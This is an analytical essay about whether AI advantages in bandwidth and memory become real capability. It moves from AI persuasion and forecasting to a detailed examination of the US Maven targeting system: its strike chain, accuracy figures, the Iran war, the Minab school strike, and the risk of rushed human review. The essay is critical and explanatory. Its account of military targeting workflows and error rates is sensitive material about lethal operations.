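*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The evidence on persuasion strongly contradicts the general claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations with strangers. But the experiments did not test the narrower prediction, because agreeing with a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from acting against one's own interests, and no human team had AI help.

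The results still support the principle behind the prediction, that machines outperform people at tasks where human limits restrict performance. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have overlooked that persuasion by text is such a task, because people recall and type facts slowly.

Their forecasting prediction has held up better, since bots now match the best human forecasters but have not clearly passed them. This could be because both are close to the irreducible error, but the two would also match briefly if the bots were still improving and happened to be passing the human level now. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

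Cheaper forecasts could matter a great deal even if they are no better. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A government could therefore get forecasts on hundreds of risks instead of a few. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, by the company's own account, has worked for the British government and has customers who use its forecasts in trading.

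A government deciding on a policy needs conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if it cut police funding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought it weaker than top superforecasters in November 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are expanding the essay into a book, due in 2027. Several more tournaments should have taken place by then. If better models keep tying with the Pros, forecasts on questions of this kind probably can't get much more accurate. If the bots move clearly ahead, even the best human forecasters were missing something they could have known.

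## Military targeting with Maven

Choosing targets in a war is largely office work. Analysts search images and intercepted messages, compare them with reports and maps, and tell commanders what they have found. As in persuasion and forecasting, their output depends on how much they can read, recall and pass on in the time available. The US military's Maven Smart System takes over much of this work, so it is a good test of whether machine advantages in bandwidth and memory can become strategic capability.

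The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone video, because its drones were recording far more than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions five people who watched video feeds all day and still missed a lot. Satellites produce even more imagery. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts.

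Google supplied some of the early technology but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, which puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

### From detection to a strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the steps between noticing an object and firing at it. The table combines this list with CSIS's description of the software.

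| Step | Main human limit | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify an object | Reading | Marks possible targets in images | Confirm or reject the label |
| Locate it | Communication | Shows its position on a shared map | Check the position |
| Decide whether it is a lawful target | Recall, then judgement | Displays stored intelligence about the site | Judge its military purpose and the risk to civilians |
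| Set priorities | Recall, then judgement | Keeps the list of targets | Decide which targets matter most |
| Assign a weapon | Recall and communication | Ranks aircraft and launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one and approve the strike |
| Fire and check the result | Communication | Passes on the order and collects images of the damage | Fire, then assess the damage |

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early test at an army base in North Carolina in 2020. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a disused tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, which fired. The process took 743 minutes, and the Army has since reportedly reduced it to less than one minute.

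Much of the time saved had been spent collecting information. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, said people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. By Amdahl's law, software that collected everything instantly would let them work up to 33 times as fast. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine systems.

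Maven has more recently added language models, starting with Anthropic's Claude. They help staff ask questions about documents in ordinary language, look for patterns in thousands of detections and compare possible plans, but they don't pick out vehicles in images. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson, who has written a book about the project, for the estimate that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. An anonymous official also told her the increase was fivefold, but no outsider has tested that figure.

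### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had a staff of more than 2,000, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

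The hundredfold saving in staff comes from a loose comparison. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. The study doesn't explain whether "performance" meant the number of targets, the speed or the share of correct decisions, and it leaves out operational details because the system is still in use. It also compares a new cell that worked in exercises with an old one that worked in a war, where the enemy hides and a mistake can kill civilians.

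The figure of 20 also leaves out people who worked elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped build the system, their engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises, and other workers labelled the images that trained the software. Twenty years of ordinary progress in networks and digital maps must account for some of the saving. Nobody has published a fairer test, in which a second cell of 20 people would have the same data and map but no image recognition or language models.

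A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. This is a more modest gain, less than a threefold increase in speed, and it leaves him about 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. It is compatible with the larger figure because software can replace most of the people who gather and pass on information without speeding up the person who decides by nearly as much.

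### Accuracy in good weather and snow

Maven can process far more images than people can, but it has not always been as good at recognising what is in them. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that one week into the first combat trials, Maven identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in snow.

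A program that is less accurate than human analysts can still find more targets. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles, and analysts have time to examine only 5 per cent of the images. At 84 per cent accuracy, they will find about four tanks. Maven examines every image and finds 60. If it also mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for tanks, it produces 100 false alarms, so most of its proposals are wrong. If analysts then check these proposals with 84 per cent accuracy, they will keep about 50 tanks and 16 other vehicles.

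Analysts working with Maven find twelve times as many tanks as they would alone, but about a quarter of the entries on the final list are wrong. The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which the published figures don't include. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but doesn't give an accuracy rate.

The poor results in snow fit a warning from the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, that such programs are reliable only in conditions like those in which they were trained. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven was not ready for snow or tanks, so US staff collected new images and got companies to retrain the software overnight. Soldiers in the exercises sometimes switched an algorithm off when they noticed its accuracy falling, but this safeguard works only if someone has time to notice.

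### The Iran war

Maven has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official's figure of over 100,000 for September 2026. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

The largest documented use began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's commander has said that AI tools reduced some processes from days or hours to seconds. However, the command has not explained exactly what the commercial software did, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

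Claims about how much Maven contributed also differ. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the earlier limit. Palantir's technology chief, who has an interest in promoting the product, claimed only that US forces could do more than twice as much per day, with far fewer analysts. News reports named Claude as the language model involved, while Stanley later credited a version of xAI's Grok with helping to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. It isn't publicly known how many of the targets Maven found and how many were already on a list.

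### The school in Minab

A site in the southern Iranian town of Minab was already on a target list. On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school there and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives an account by anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not released its report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

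The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017 and a football field a year later. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a different system from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

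Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to the officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that much of the work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took staff minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, which the government had cut, reviewed the site. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks old intelligence and has reportedly found some anomalies.

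The failure at Minab was partly a failure of memory. The military had stored the warning, and a computer could have kept it word for word for decades, but the planners couldn't use it because their database had no link to it. Better links between databases might have saved the school, which is an argument for systems like Maven. But the staff also relied on the system for a check that nobody had instructed it to run.

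Even a correct detection can lead to a terrible mistake. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but did not identify who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and cost a third his arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

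Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose, but the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, and the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier in 2017. The increase is weak evidence against the software, but it counts against claims that AI has already made targeting safer.

### Seconds per target

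Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 people split the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, not enough time to read 300 words. A single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Speed affects the number of mistakes twice, because it increases the number of proposals and leaves less time to check each one. If N is the number of proposals, e the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, then:

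mistaken strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are wrong. With 100 proposals and careful reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors, one mistaken strike gets through. With ten times as many proposals and hurried reviewers who catch only 20 per cent of the errors, 40 get through.

Some of the most direct testimony about hurried review concerns a different system, Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli officers using it sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. His anonymous sources said they knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine each target independently. GZERO Media reports that Manson has a similar worry about Maven and thinks the pace is quietly eroding people's ability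 to cross-check.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That is possible if commanders spend some of the time saved on checking. At one target per person per hour, 125 people could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran in one eight-hour shift, and the 2003 cell had far more staff than that. Before Minab, the government instead cut the teams that protect civilians and then demanded a huge opening attack.

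### Faster targeting and victory

An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that most military problems begin with finding and confirming a target faster and more reliably than the enemy. The argument is most convincing for moving targets. If a missile launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, a targeting process that takes twelve hours will be too slow, however careful it is, while one that takes five minutes may let forces destroy the launcher before it fires again.

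Ukraine provides the strongest evidence from a real war. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022. US staff trained it on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv and passed locations to the Ukrainians, who sometimes acted within seconds. Russia's failure to take the capital was a strategic success for Ukraine. Maven may have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from those of Ukrainian resistance and Russia's supply problems.

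Critics reply that once targeting is fast, something else limits what an army can achieve. The figures from Iran support them. Manson gave totals of 1,000 targets after one day, about 6,000 after ten, and 7,800 by the time of her interview, published on 27 March. That is about 560 a day from the second day to the tenth, and roughly 100 to 200 a day afterwards, depending on when she gave the interview. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, US forces used a fifth of its capacity on the first day and only a few per cent after the tenth. The pace may have slowed because good targets became scarce or because commanders wanted to save missiles, and faster software would not have helped in either case.

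At 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell could approve all 7,800 targets in less than eight hours. It would still need a weapon for each, and long-range missiles take many months to build. It would also need current intelligence, which was missing at Minab, and lawyers with enough information to weigh a strike's military value against the likely harm to civilians. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the Minab strike a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A government can lose support over such an attack and be unable to regain it through any number of correct strikes.

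Speed might matter more in a short, intense war. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, hopes that large numbers of autonomous weapons could hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for a month while reinforcements arrive. If the success of that defence depended on finding ships quickly, faster targeting would have strategic as well as tactical value. But the plan is untested, and Manson reports that the drones' onboard target recognition has not worked well so far.

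Achieving political aims is the hardest part to speed up. Bateman points out that the Pentagon has mistaken large numbers, such as body counts, for progress towards winning a war. Manson gives the example of Russia, which misjudged Ukraine's will to fight, an error that a longer list of targets would not have corrected. In Iran, thousands of strikes in the first weeks did not end the war quickly. Maven has very probably increased the number of targets that a small staff can handle, but there is no public evidence that it has won or shortened a war.
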